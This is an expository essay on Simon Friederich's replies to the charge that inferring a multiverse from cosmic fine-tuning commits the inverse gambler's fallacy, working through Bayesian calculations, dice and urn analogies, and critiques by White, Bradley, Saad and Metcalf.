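# Simon Friederich's reply to the charge that inferring a multiverse from fine-tuning is an inverse gambler's fallacy

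## Why would inferring many universes from fine-tuning be a gambler's mistake?

Several constants of nature appear to have values that, if slightly different, would have made life impossible. Some physicists and philosophers take this as evidence for a multiverse, a large collection of universes in which the constants differ. The philosopher of science Ian Hacking objected in 1987 that this inference commits the inverse gambler's fallacy, and the philosopher Roger White gave the objection its most detailed form in 2000. On their view, someone who infers many universes from ours makes the same mistake as a gambler who sees one double six and concludes that there must have been many rolls.

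Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, has answered the charge in two ways. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, suggested that accepted standards of rationality may not settle whether the inference is fallacious. Friederich (2019), in *A New Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse*, did not try to settle that dispute and instead gave a different argument, which takes for granted that our universe permits life. Understanding either answer requires understanding the charge, which depends on some physics and a little probability theory.

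### Fine-tuning and the case for many universes

In this debate, fine-tuning is the claim that life is possible only if certain constants, laws or initial conditions lie in a very narrow range. One example is the masses of the two lightest quarks, the up and the down. A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark, and a neutron contains one up and two downs. *The Multiverse and Particle Physics* (Donoghue 2016) gives the up quark's mass as 2.1 MeV and the down quark's as 4.7 MeV (an MeV, a million electronvolts, is a unit of mass in particle physics). The down quark's greater mass adds about 2.4 MeV to the neutron's mass relative to the proton's, while electromagnetic effects add about 1.0 MeV to the proton's. The neutron is therefore heavier by a little over 1 MeV, and hydrogen is stable only because of this difference.

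Donoghue estimates that the proton would be unstable if the up quark were just 1 MeV heavier. If it were 12 MeV heavier, even the protons inside nuclei would turn into neutrons, and no atoms would exist. If the down quark were a few MeV heavier, deuterium, the first step in building heavier elements, would break up, and if it were perhaps 10 MeV heavier, only hydrogen would exist. The heaviest quark has a mass of about 170,000 MeV, so the window for the up quark is less than a ten-thousandth of the known range of quark masses.

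These figures assume that everything else stays fixed. Some of the limits disappear if several masses change together, although Donoghue thinks the permitted region stays very small even then. Nobody knows how a deeper theory would distribute the possible values over their range. *Fine-Tuning*, Friederich's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also reports the physicist Fred Adams's view that the habitable range of parameters is quite considerable. Both sides in the dispute over the gambler's fallacy leave these questions to physicists. They grant that life needs finely tuned constants and ask what follows from that.

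The multiverse is supposed to explain fine-tuning because, if there are enough universes and their constants vary widely enough, at least one will very probably permit life. Nobody should be surprised to live in such a universe, since nobody could live in any other. This bias, in which observers can find only what is compatible with their existence, is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers usually state the argument in Bayesian terms. On the Bayesian account of evidence, an observation supports one theory over another only if the first theory makes the observation more probable than the second does. The probability of the evidence on the assumption that a theory is true is that theory's likelihood. The probability of the theory before the evidence comes in is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. For a multiverse theory M, a single-universe theory U and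 a piece of evidence R, Bayes' theorem gives

P(M | R) / P(U | R) = [P(R | M) / P(R | U)] × [P(M) / P(U)].

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. In the standard argument, which Friederich calls the old argument, R is the proposition that at least one universe has the right laws and constants for life. R is close to certain if there is a vast and varied multiverse, but very improbable if there is only one universe and life requires fine-tuning. Suppose someone initially thinks a multiverse is a thousand times less likely than a single universe, and gives a single universe a one-in-a-million chance of permitting life. The evidence multiplies the odds by nearly a million, so the multiverse becomes about a thousand times more likely than a single universe. A single universe would remain more likely only if the person had favored it very strongly at the start.

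### The dice

Hacking's objection starts with an onlooker asking a gambler to bet on whether the next roll of the dice is the first of the night or follows many others. The gambler asks to see the roll before betting, and the onlooker agrees for a small fee. The dice show a double six. The gambler says that this makes a difference and bets that there have been quite a few earlier rolls.

A double six on this throw is equally probable whether the throw is the first of the evening or follows a hundred others, so by the Bayesian test the gambler has learned nothing about the number of throws. Hacking called the mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy because it reverses the ordinary gambler's fallacy, in which a player who has gone all night without a double six thinks that one is due. That player reasons from past rolls to the next, while Hacking's gambler reasons from the present roll back to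 the past.

Hacking used the story to criticize only one kind of multiverse. The physicist John Wheeler had described a series of universes that follow one another in time, each with no trace of the earlier ones. Hacking thought that anyone who inferred such a series from the order in our universe was reasoning like the gambler. He exempted a picture he associated with the physicist Brandon Carter, in which all possible universes exist side by side. According to van Brakel's *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?* (1988), the reasoning was that our world "simply exists" on Carter's picture, whereas on Wheeler's it exists by chance.

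Van Brakel saw no logical difference between universes that exist in sequence and universes that exist together. He imagined a many-handed deity who makes universes by drawing tokens from urns, at first one draw at a time and later with all hands at once. The change of method doesn't affect the probabilities. White later drew a similar conclusion and applied the charge to every multiverse, whether its universes exist in sequence or together. This seems right wherever chance fixes the constants of each universe separately. A gambler who sees a double six and infers that a hundred other tables are in play at that moment reasons no better than one who infers a hundred earlier rolls. Hacking's exemption keeps some force only if every possible universe is certain to exist, because then a universe like ours was bound to be among them.

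### White's argument

White asks us to think of each universe as a die with a very large number of sides, n. Each side stands for one possible combination of constants and initial conditions, all of them equally probable, and only one side permits life. The universes do not affect one another; they are, in White's phrase, "like independent rolls of a die". White then separates two propositions that the standard argument tends to run together:

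E: our universe permits life.

E': some universe permits life.

To keep E about one particular universe, White gives ours a name, α, and understands E as the claim that α permits life. (A postscript of 2003 drops the name and puts the point in the first person.)

Suppose that there are k universes. Each has a probability of 1 − 1/n of failing to permit life. Because they are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − 1/n)^k, and so

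P(E' | k universes) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k.

This grows with k and approaches 1. The probability of E behaves differently. It concerns one die only, and the number of other dice has no effect on how that one lands:

P(E | k universes) = 1/n, whatever k is.

A pair of ordinary dice shows how far the two can diverge. A double six has a probability of 1/36, or about 0.028. With a single roll, that is also the probability that a double six turns up somewhere. With 100 rolls the probability of at least one double six rises to 0.94, so the bare news that somebody has rolled one would favour a hundred rolls over a single roll by about 34 to 1. But the roll that you watched had a probability of 0.028 of coming up double six in either case, and watching it favours neither hypothesis. White's complaint against the multiverse argument, known as the this-universe objection, is that we are in the position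 of someone who has watched one roll. (The assumption of equally probable sides only keeps the arithmetic simple. All that the argument needs is that our universe's chance of permitting life be the same with or without the others.)

A defender of the multiverse could reply that anyone who knows that our universe permits life (E) also knows that some universe does (E'). Since E' supports the multiverse, the defender could argue from E' instead.

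White answers with the requirement of total evidence, which says that we generally may not replace a specific piece of evidence with a weaker one that follows from it. Suppose that I feel sick, and somebody suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would not make me feel sick, but it would make it more likely that someone in the room feels sick. Since I feel sick, someone does, yet nobody would accept this as a reason to think that Adam got drunk. If I had heard only that someone in the room was sick, I might have suspected Adam, but I already know that I am sick, so the weaker fact that someone is sick gives me no further evidence.

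The dice show why the rule matters. A double six somewhere (E') is about 34 times more probable with 100 rolls than with one. But given E', the probability that the watched roll is a double six is only about 0.03 with 100 rolls, compared with 1 with a single roll. The two factors cancel exactly, so seeing a double six on the watched roll doesn't favor 100 rolls over one. Someone who considers only E' leaves out the second factor and wrongly favors 100 rolls.

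Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, accept White's point about specific evidence but reject his conclusion, because they doubt that the probability of E stays the same however many universes there are. Others have attacked the rule itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Epstein argued in 2017 that the rule should not apply in cases of this kind, and several philosophers have since defended it. Even if White's argument succeeds, it does not count against the existence of other universes, and a physicist with independent grounds for believing in them could accept every step of it.

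### Jane and the sleepers

John Leslie and P. J. McGrath independently published the earliest replies to Hacking in 1988. Both objected that he had overlooked an observation selection effect. The gambler could have seen any result, but we could not have observed a lifeless universe. McGrath thought a fairer comparison would be with someone who has to wait outside the casino until a particular remarkable result comes up. When called in, that person does have reason to think there have been many rolls.

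White accepts that there is a selection effect but denies that it is enough to justify the inference. *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (Goff 2024) compares two cases that illustrate this point. In the first, which follows McGrath, Jane sleeps while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. The players will wake her only if at least one of them rolls a double six. Jane wakes and infers that there were several players. Her reasoning is sound, because the probability of her waking was 0.028 with one player and 0.94 with 100.

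In the second case, Jane is one of an unknown number of sleepers, each with a partner who rolls a pair of dice once. Each partner wakes their own sleeper only if they roll a double six. Jane wakes and again infers that there were many players. This time she is wrong to do so, because her partner's probability of rolling a double six was 0.028 regardless of how many other people were rolling.

Jane could not have been awake to observe a failure in either case, so the selection effect that Leslie and McGrath pointed to is present in both. Yet only the first inference is sound, because in that case any double six, from any player, would have woken her. The corresponding claim about cosmology is that we would have existed if any universe at all had permitted life. White sees no reason to believe this. If the constants had been right in another universe and wrong in ours, that universe might have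 had inhabitants, but they would have been other people. White says we were not "disembodied spirits waiting for a big bang" to give us somewhere to live. Epstein replies that we were also not disembodied spirits watching this universe in particular and hoping it would suit us.

Unlike us, Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice. Goff has heard this objection in conversation from both scientists and philosophers, and offers a case that avoids it. In this case, Jane was conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and she discovers that her doctor, during a breakdown, rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg and would have gone ahead only on a double six. Jane would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors must have done the same with other eggs. She would be right to suspect repeated rolls if her own doctor might have kept rolling for her egg, but that would correspond to our universe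 having many attempts at its constants, whereas a multiverse theorist infers many universes. The case removes the difference in timing, but it assumes that Jane could have come only from that egg. The two sides disagree about whether we could have come only from this universe.

According to Friederich, the rival urn analogies that Darren Bradley and Klaas Landsman have proposed for the multiverse argument reflect the same disagreement. White thinks it is a mistake to suppose that we might have existed in some other universe. Bradley, Cory Juhl, and Neil Manson and Michael Thrush see nothing wrong with supposing this. If they are right, our position is like Jane's in the first case, and fine-tuning can count as evidence for a multiverse, whereas if White is right, our position is like hers in the second. Much therefore depends on whether we would have existed if a different universe had been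 the one to permit life, and measuring quark masses does not seem able to settle that question.

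## Can the charge be settled by comparing our universe with our planet?

Two urn models put numbers on the disagreement over whether we could have lived in another universe. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, describes an urn that holds one ball if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A further toss for each ball decides whether it is large or small. Someone then opens a hole too narrow for a large ball, and a small ball comes out. With one ball in the urn, the probability of this was 1/2. With two balls it was 3/4, since only a pair of large balls would have prevented it. The probability of two balls therefore rises from 1/2 to

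(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 0.6.

If the hole had let balls of either size through, a randomly drawn ball would have had a 1/2 probability of being small whether there was one ball or two, so the draw would not have been evidence about the number of balls. In Bradley's model, small balls represent universes that permit life, and the narrow hole represents the fact that only such universes can be observed. The rarer small balls are, the more strongly drawing one through the narrow hole supports two balls. When they are extremely rare, drawing one raises the probability of two balls to nearly 2/3, and a hypothesis with more balls gains more.

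Landsman (2015), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, thinks this urn is the wrong analogy. In his version, tails means two urns with one ball each, and the observer can draw from only one of them. The probability of a small ball from that urn was 1/2 whether or not there was a second urn, so the probability of two urns stays at 1/2. The narrow hole is still there, but it makes no difference. Landsman makes the same point about a comparison by the astronomer Martin Rees, who likened the multiverse to a clothes shop with so much stock that nobody should be surprised to find a suit that fits. Landsman thinks we need to explain why the particular suit in front of the customer fits.

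In Bradley's urn example, drawing any small ball is enough, which assumes that we could have lived in any universe that permits life. Landsman considers this assumption unwarranted metaphysics, because it treats any universe with the right properties as ours. Bradley argues that another universe might have supplied whatever a person's existence requires, whether a planet with a certain history or even particular matter, and that each extra universe slightly raises the chance of that person existing.

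Bradley also argues that even if we could have lived only in this universe, more universes would make it likelier that this one exists. In his example, a million people are each paired with one possible roll of the dice. If there is only one roll, only the person paired with it goes to a laboratory, falls asleep and wakes on a double six. If there are a million rolls, everyone goes. Anyone who arrives at the laboratory therefore has excellent reason to believe there are a million rolls, but Bradley acknowledges that the double six adds nothing to that reason. Friederich replies on White's behalf that our universe's suitability for life needs explaining, not its existence. Bradley's argument would work just as well if life needed no fine-tuning, so it does little to support an argument from fine-tuning.

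Friederich finds nothing that forces a choice between the urns. He looks instead for real cases that resemble the problem of the constants more closely.

### Earth

Life could not have evolved on Earth if the planet's mass, its distance from the Sun or its supply of certain chemical elements had been very different. Yet nobody seems to be looking for a theory on which planets like Earth have to be habitable. The natural explanation is that there are enormously many planets, that a few of them were likely to be suitable, and that we could only have found ourselves on one of those. Multiverse theorists explain our universe's suitability for life in the same way. If this reasoning is right, people who had never observed another planet could have inferred from Earth's suitability for life that there were many.

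White's objection has a planetary counterpart, which is that the existence of other planets does not make it any more likely that this one is habitable. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush considered this "this planet" objection in 2003 and dismissed it as "clearly" no good. Their reason, as Saad (2025) explains in *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse*, is that Earth is not special apart from the features that life needs. If the constellations spelled out a message that was readable only from Earth, we would want to know why this planet was the habitable one. Since they don't, we have no need to ask. Saad points out that this reason is not enough for Manson and Thrush, because even if Earth's suitability doesn't call for an explanation, that is no reason to think that other planets explain it.

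Friederich's own answer to Manson and Thrush is that the objector can consistently call Earth's suitability a lucky coincidence. They can still accept all of modern astronomy. They will not expect a law of nature or a designer to explain why Earth is habitable, because the many barren planets show that planets in general are not. They disagree with the other side only about whether the inference to many planets would have been sound before anyone had observed them. Astronomers no longer need that inference, so their work does not depend on who is right.

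### Half a billion years of ancestors

Friederich's other comparison concerns our ancestors over the last 500 million years. Every one of them lived long enough to reproduce, and enough of their young survived to continue the line. Given the dangers animals face in the wild, the odds against this were enormous.

Natural selection is much of the explanation for why our ancestors all managed to reproduce, since it accounts for why organisms in general are well adapted. It also requires many organisms, because a species dies out unless it produces more young than survive. But good adaptation only makes reproduction more likely. Suppose it gave each ancestor a 90 percent chance of reproducing. The chance that 1,000 of them in a row would succeed is 0.9^1000, or less than one in 10^45, and 500 million years contain far more than 1,000 generations. Our ancestors also needed traits that suited whatever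 conditions came next. Selection explains why the organisms that reproduced in each generation tended to be better adapted than those that didn't, but it leaves open why every one of our ancestors reproduced.

One can fill the gap with a selection effect. We picked out these animals because they were our ancestors, and only animals that reproduce can be ancestors. Or one can say that they, and we, were simply lucky. Friederich considers both answers coherent and thinks that biologists could switch between them without changing how they work. We know on independent grounds that our ancestors had many siblings and cousins who did less well, so nobody has to infer from our ancestors' success that those relatives existed.

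This comparison may be less neutral than Friederich suggests. If a distant ancestor had died young and her sister had reproduced instead, the people alive today would presumably be different people. So the sister's existence does not seem to make ours more likely, which is what White says about other universes. Bradley can answer White by supposing that our whole line of ancestors might have arisen in another universe, but he cannot say that here, because the alternative is a different line. Anyone who defends the inference from our ancestors' luck to their many siblings has to hold that it doesn't matter which people exist, as long as somebody is there to ask the question.

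### From two coherent answers to no answer

Friederich concludes that the comparisons cannot show whether the multiverse inference is sound, though he had hoped they would. Appeals to many planets and many siblings look like good reasoning, but we already know that the planets and siblings exist. Without that knowledge, someone could bring the inverse gambler's charge against both inferences, just as they can against the multiverse inference. He suggests that the problem of the constants may be too different from any problem with an agreed solution. Whether the inference is fallacious may then have "no determinate answer", at least by established standards of rationality.

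He offers this only as a possibility to take seriously, and the comparisons would not support a firmer claim. They show just that each response is coherent. Someone who sees a coin land heads a hundred times can coherently put it down to luck, but most of us would say that they ought to suspect the coin. To show that neither response is rationally required, Friederich would have to rule out every accepted standard that goes beyond consistency, such as a preference for theories that leave fewer coincidences unexplained. He reports that philosophers disagree and that he knows of no decisive reason on either side, which is weak evidence that no such reason exists.

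Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, argues that we should not treat fine-tuning as a brute coincidence, because it is far more probable on the alternatives to chance than on chance alone. If he is right, the lucky-coincidence answer is doubtful for the constants. But his alternatives include a designer and undiscovered physics as well as a multiverse, and he takes no position on which is best. White could therefore agree that fine-tuning calls for an explanation and still deny that other universes provide one.

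Saad thinks we can learn more from the planets than Friederich allows. An ancient thinker could not have been sure whether other planets, if there were any, would explain Earth's suitability for life. We have since learned both that life needs special planetary conditions and that planets are extremely numerous. Saad argues that it would be a remarkable and misleading coincidence for both facts to be true if they had no explanatory connection. He concludes that we have evidence of a connection and, by analogy, evidence that other universes would explain our universe's constants. He compares this to finding a hole in the floor and learning that Bruce poured his favorite chemical there. Even someone who knows nothing about the chemical can conclude that it probably made the hole.

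This should sway people who were already unsure about the connection, but it is less clear that it should sway White. Suppose someone wins on a scratch card and then learns that the shop sold ten million of them. The winner has also been lucky and found that the card belongs to a large collection, but knows that the other cards did not affect the odds on this one. The size of the collection is no reason to reconsider that. White would say the same of planets. Saad also offers a simple induction that avoids this difficulty. Our planet, which we found to be finely suited to life, turned out to belong to a large and varied collection, so perhaps our universe does too. The induction does not require other universes to make ours more hospitable. But it rests on very few cases, even if we follow Saad in counting organisms as another.

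Saad uses a simple model to show that fine-tuning would still support a multiverse even if the charge were undecided. One coin decides whether one person or two people will roll a pair of dice. Another decides whether you will wake if anyone rolls a double six, or only if the roller assigned to you does. You wake. The probability of this was 0.028 with one roller. With two, it was either 0.028 or about 0.055, depending on the second coin, for an average of 0.041. Waking therefore raises the probability of two rollers from 1/2 to about 0.6. If the choice were between one roller and 100, waking would favor 100 by about 17 to 1, compared with 34 to 1 if you were certain that anyone's double six would wake you. Being evenly split over White's objection thus halves the strength of the evidence in this case but still leaves a good deal of it.

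Friederich could reply that Saad's coin has landed one way or the other and the sleeper merely doesn't know which, whereas the question about universes may have no determinate answer. If it has none, there is nothing to be ignorant of, and it is unclear what we should average. Still, Friederich asks us only to take that possibility seriously. Anyone who does so while giving some probability to Bradley's view seems to have a reason to become more confident in a multiverse.

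### Looking for other universes

If we had direct evidence of universes with different constants, it would matter little whether we cited a selection effect or called ourselves lucky, just as it matters little for planets. Friederich adds that a designer would then be a less attractive explanation. White concedes that a designer who wanted life somewhere would have little reason to put it in our universe in particular.

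The best-known candidate for such evidence comes from eternal inflation. As *Cosmology using numerical relativity* (2024) explains, bubbles of lower-energy space can form inside a region in an unstable state, and if that region expands faster than bubbles form, they never fill it. Our observable universe would lie inside one bubble. String theory allows an enormous number of low-energy states with different constants, and combining it with eternal inflation gives the landscape multiverse. If another bubble had collided with ours, it might have left a mark on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation from the early universe.

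No one has found the imprint of a bubble collision. Cai, Zhang and Guan call such collisions "observationally unconfirmed" in *Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields* (2025, revised March 2026). Existing microwave data limit the two numbers that describe the imprint's strength to roughly one part in ten thousand. Cai and colleagues propose using light scattered by electrons in distant parts of the universe, because it carries information about the sky as seen from there. They forecast that combining a next-generation microwave survey with a large galaxy survey could improve the limits about tenfold, assuming that the direction of the collision is known in advance.

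Continued failure to find a collision would not refute eternal inflation, because the size of the signal depends on several unknowns, including how inflation proceeded after our bubble formed and what the other bubble was like. A detection would be a major discovery, but it would establish only one other bubble, not a vast collection, and physicists would still have to show that its constants differed from ours.

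Friederich accepts that a multiverse theory could be testable in principle even if most of its universes never interact with ours. If the theory implied that some constant had nearly the same value in every universe, and rival theories did not, we could measure that constant in our universe, and a match would support the theory. The landscape multiverse is a poor candidate for this kind of test because so many of its constants vary between universes.

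Cosmologists therefore usually add a typicality assumption, which says that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from some class of observers across the multiverse. Our measurements then count against the theory if they would be unusual within that class. Cosmologists have to choose the class, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in practice they use stand-ins for observers, such as the share of ordinary matter that ends up in large galaxies. Friederich has since argued that having so much freedom in this choice makes the resulting predictions prone to confirmation bias.

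The problem is worse because the landscape multiverse appears to contain infinitely many observers, and proportions in an infinite collection depend on how one counts. For example, the proportion of odd numbers among the whole numbers approaches one half if we list them in the usual order, but two thirds if we list two odd numbers for each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on. Cosmologists call this difficulty for the multiverse the measure problem, and they have no agreed solution.

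Evidence of this kind would also probably not be independent of the original dispute. Landsman supports his case against Bradley by citing the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who object to the idea that we exist separately from our physical description and could have turned up somewhere else. Someone who rejects Bradley's urn for that reason is unlikely to trust a test that treats us as a random draw from the inhabitants of every universe.

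## Does treating life as background information avoid the charge?

In his second response, Friederich takes for granted that our universe permits life. He models this response on a disagreement about gravity between the physicists Paul Dirac and Robert Dicke.

### Dirac's large numbers

The electric attraction between an electron and a proton is roughly 10^40 times as strong as the gravitational attraction between them. The age of the universe, in the natural time units of atomic physics, is also roughly 10^40. Dirac proposed in 1938 that this was no accident and that the two numbers stay roughly equal at all times. As the universe ages, the ratio of the forces would then have to grow too, and Dirac conjectured that it does so because gravity gets weaker.

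Dicke replied in 1961 that the coincidence is no reason to give up constant gravity. Observers like us need a star such as the Sun and chemical elements that earlier stars made and scattered when they exploded. Those elements did not exist in the very early universe, and in the distant future stars like the Sun will have burned out. How long such a star burns depends on the strength of gravity, and its lifetime in atomic units is near the same enormous number. The two numbers are far apart in other eras, when there are no observers.

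Friederich puts the exchange in Bayesian terms. Dirac thought the coincidence much more probable if gravity weakens than if it stays constant, and this difference could outweigh the greater initial plausibility of standard cosmology. But our evidence is that the coincidence holds here and now, and our background information includes the fact that we live near a star like the Sun. Given this background, we were about as likely to observe the coincidence under constant gravity as under weakening gravity, so observing it doesn't favor Dirac's theory. This assumes that standard cosmology remains more plausible once we add the fact about stars to the background, which seems safe because both theories allow for an era with such stars.

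In 1974, Brandon Carter cited Dicke's reply as an example of anthropic reasoning, which takes account of the conditions that observers need. John Leslie later discussed it together with the fine-tuning argument for a multiverse, as if the two were the same kind of reasoning. Friederich thinks this comparison is misleading. Dicke assumed that observers exist and asked what they should expect to see, whereas defenders of the standard argument treat the existence of a life-friendly universe as the evidence.

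### The new argument

The new argument follows Dicke's pattern. It compares two theories about some constant of nature. The multiverse theory, M, implies that the constant takes many different values in different universes. The single-universe theory, U₀, gives it the measured value everywhere. Let v be the evidence that the constant has this value in our universe, and let L be background information which includes the fact that our universe permits life but leaves the value of the constant open. Bayes' theorem then gives

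P(M | v, L) / P(U₀ | v, L) = [P(v | M, L) / P(v | U₀, L)] × [P(M | L) / P(U₀ | L)].

U₀ starts with a large advantage over M. Its likelihood is 1, because it implies that we will find exactly the value we do find, whereas M's likelihood is much lower, because M is compatible with our finding any of a wide range of values. Critics of multiverse theories often make this point when they complain that such theories predict very little.

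M may partly offset this disadvantage with a higher prior. Physicists have found no theoretical reason why many constants have the values they do, and simplicity would have led them to expect quite different values for some. A single-universe theory that includes those values may therefore look rather arbitrary, whereas one can imagine an elegant multiverse theory with few unexplained constants. Friederich's argument does not require M to have the higher prior, but the prior affects M's final probability.

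Fine-tuning enters the argument only at this point. Suppose physicists discover that life is possible only if the constant is very close to its measured value. Anyone in the multiverse who can measure the constant will then find a value in that narrow range. Given M and the fact that our universe permits life, the measured value is much less surprising than it seemed, so M's likelihood goes up. The likelihood of U₀ was already 1 and cannot change. Friederich doubts that this is ordinary Bayesian updating, because nobody has made a new observation. Physicists have come to understand better what M implies for observers, and he represents this by revising the probabilities.

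He must also assume that fine-tuning has no separate effect on the priors. If the ratio of the priors stays about the same while M's likelihood rises, M becomes more probable relative to U₀.

Friederich gives no figures, but an example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose M distributes universes evenly over 1,000 values of the constant, and physicists at first think life could exist with any of them. The probability of finding the measured value is then 0.001 on M and 1 on U₀. If physicists then discover that only 10 of the values permit life, and observers are equally common at each, the probability on M rises to 0.1.

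If the prior odds were 5 to 1 in favor of M, then after the measurement, but before anyone knew about fine-tuning, they were 0.005 to 1, a probability of about 0.5 percent. Learning about fine-tuning raises the odds to 0.5 to 1, or about 33 percent. With prior odds of 20 to 1, it raises M's probability from about 2 percent to about 67 percent. The odds increase a hundredfold in both cases, but M ends up more probable than U₀ only if it was a very attractive theory to begin with. Friederich concludes that fine-tuning may make it rational to raise our confidence in a multiverse at least somewhat, but that whether we should believe in one depends on how good the available theories are.

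Friederich can accept White's this-universe objection because he does not use the fact that our universe permits life as evidence for M. He also does not claim that M makes the measured value more probable than U₀ does. Even after physicists discover the fine-tuning, that value has a probability of 0.1 on M and 1 on U₀. He claims only that M's disadvantage is smaller than it looked, and the gambler's mistake in reasoning from the double six does not involve a claim of that kind.

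The new argument also avoids a difficulty with the standard argument's priors, which have to represent the opinions of someone who does not know that any universe permits life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Bradley Monton found this standpoint bizarre, because such a person would have to be unaware of being alive. Cory Juhl suspected that anyone who gave a multiverse a substantial prior from this standpoint would be tacitly relying on evidence that already implies life-friendly conditions. Citing those conditions as further evidence would then count them twice. Friederich (2021), in *Problems with Priors*, replies that double counting is avoidable in principle, since there could be evidence for a particular multiverse theory that is unrelated to fine-tuning. The new argument avoids the problem because it assumes from the start that we know our universe permits life.

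### Does fine-tuning leave the priors alone?

Friederich regards the argument's reliance on the assumption about priors as its main limitation. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf agrees that the new argument avoids the inverse gambler's fallacy, but he objected in 2021 that the assumption is unjustified. He also holds that plausible replacements for it leave other steps of the argument unjustified.

Metcalf distinguishes "indexical" arguments, which start from the fact that our universe permits life, from "existential" ones, which start from the fact that some universe does. In *Fine-Tuning the Multiverse* (2018), he had defended an indexical argument for a designer and maintained that the possibility of a multiverse does not undermine it. He recommends that multiverse theorists use existential arguments. Someone who learns that at least one royal flush has turned up can reasonably infer that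 there have been many draws, and he thinks inferring many universes from the fact that some universe permits life can be just as reasonable. Using existential arguments brings back the dispute over total evidence, which the new argument was designed to avoid.

The arithmetic alone gives a reason to doubt the assumption about priors. Suppose we measure the constant to one more digit, so it now has 10,000 possible values, 100 of which permit life. Fine-tuning still increases M's likelihood a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. But with prior odds of 20 to 1, M's posterior probability is now 17 percent instead of 67. An extra digit shouldn't count so heavily against a multiverse. The obvious remedy is to lower the prior of U₀, since it now singles out one value in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. With prior odds of 200 to 1, M is back at 67 percent. So the prior of U₀ seems to depend on how many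 other values the constant could have had, and it may then also depend on how many of those values permit life.

To see what happens if it does, return to the 1,000 values. Suppose someone gives M a probability of 1/2 and the single-universe view the other 1/2, spread evenly over 1,000 theories that each fix the constant at a different value. U₀ is one of these and gets 0.0005. The prior odds of M against U₀ are therefore 1,000 to 1. The measured value is 1,000 times more probable on U₀ than on M, so after the measurement the odds are

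1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, or 1 to 1.

Now suppose this person knows, before the measurement, that only 10 of the values permit life. Our universe does permit life, so 990 of the single-universe theories are out of the running. If the single-universe view keeps its 1/2, each of the remaining 10 theories gets 0.05, and the prior odds of M against U₀ drop to 10 to 1. The measured value is now only 10 times more probable on U₀ than on M, which gives

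10 × 1/10 = 1, or 1 to 1.

Fine-tuning has multiplied both the likelihood of M and the prior of U₀ by 100, so the person has no reason to become more confident in a multiverse.

Friederich's assumption would keep the prior odds at 1,000 to 1, and M would end up with a probability of 99 percent. But before anyone measures the constant, the ten remaining single-universe theories would each have odds of 1 to 1,000 against M, so the single-universe view as a whole would have odds of only 1 to 100. Its probability would have fallen from 50 percent to about 1 percent merely because life requires one of 10 values and our universe permits life, which is the inference White rejects. In this example, assuming that fine-tuning leaves the ratio of the priors unchanged amounts to assuming the conclusion of the standard argument.

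The calculation assumes, as White does, that the existence of life does not in itself favor M, so the single-universe view keeps its probability of 1/2. Someone who agrees with Bradley that we could have lived in any suitable universe will reject this assumption and accept the 99 percent. Boyce and Swenson reject it for the opposite reason. They argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if Hacking and White are right, the fine-tuning of our universe tends to favor a single universe, in which case a probability of 1/2 would be too high for M.

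### A precedent in the debate about design

Philosophers had already met a similar problem in arguments from fine-tuning to a designer. In *Fine-tuning and the infrared bull's-eye* (2012), John Roberts treated the existence of life as background information and the fact that life requires fine-tuning as the evidence. White had independently defended an argument of this form in 2011. Their evidence for a designer was the need for fine-tuning, whereas Friederich's evidence is the value of a constant. But all three take the existence of life as given and ask what the discovery of fine-tuning adds.

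White needed a premise much like Friederich's. He assumed that if we set aside our knowledge that life exists, the discovery that life requires fine-tuning is no evidence against a designer. Jonathan Weisberg objects to this assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Defenders of the design argument believe that a designer makes life more probable and that strict requirements for life make it less probable. If no life-friendly arrangement is more probable than any other, with or without a designer, then someone who did not know that life exists should take strict requirements as evidence against a designer. Learning that life exists favors a designer more strongly when the requirements are strict, but on Weisberg's assumptions this only offsets the earlier evidence against one.

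The cancellation has the same form as the one in the example with 1,000 values. In both cases, the discovery of fine-tuning appears to favor a theory only if we overlook how the discovery affects the priors. White could avoid Weisberg's conclusion by supposing that a designer would prefer strict laws, or would choose the laws before considering life. A multiverse theorist can't make a similar assumption, because a multiverse has no preferences.

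### Theoretical virtues

Friederich's best answer is that the priors of M and U₀ depend on theoretical virtues such as simplicity and elegance, which seem unrelated to the physical and chemical conditions for life. A theory of quark masses does not become more elegant when we learn that life needs quarks with those masses. He also compares M with one serious rival rather than a thousand variants. Friederich (2021) repeats the argument in *Multiverse Theories* with the same proviso, that fine-tuning must not make a multiverse less attractive in some other way.

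This answer works better for a single-universe theory that derives the constants from principles than for one that takes them from measurement. Einstein hoped for a theory whose principles would determine all the constants. If physicists had one that yielded the measured value, its prior would depend on how convincing those principles were, and no equally good theory would have a different value. But Friederich supports a high prior for M by pointing out that the constants we know have no such derivation. When physicists insert the measured value into a theory, they could have inserted any of the other 999 values and had an equally simple theory. Once they know that 990 of the values are incompatible with life, only 10 candidates are left to share the credence, so U₀ gains credence without becoming more elegant.

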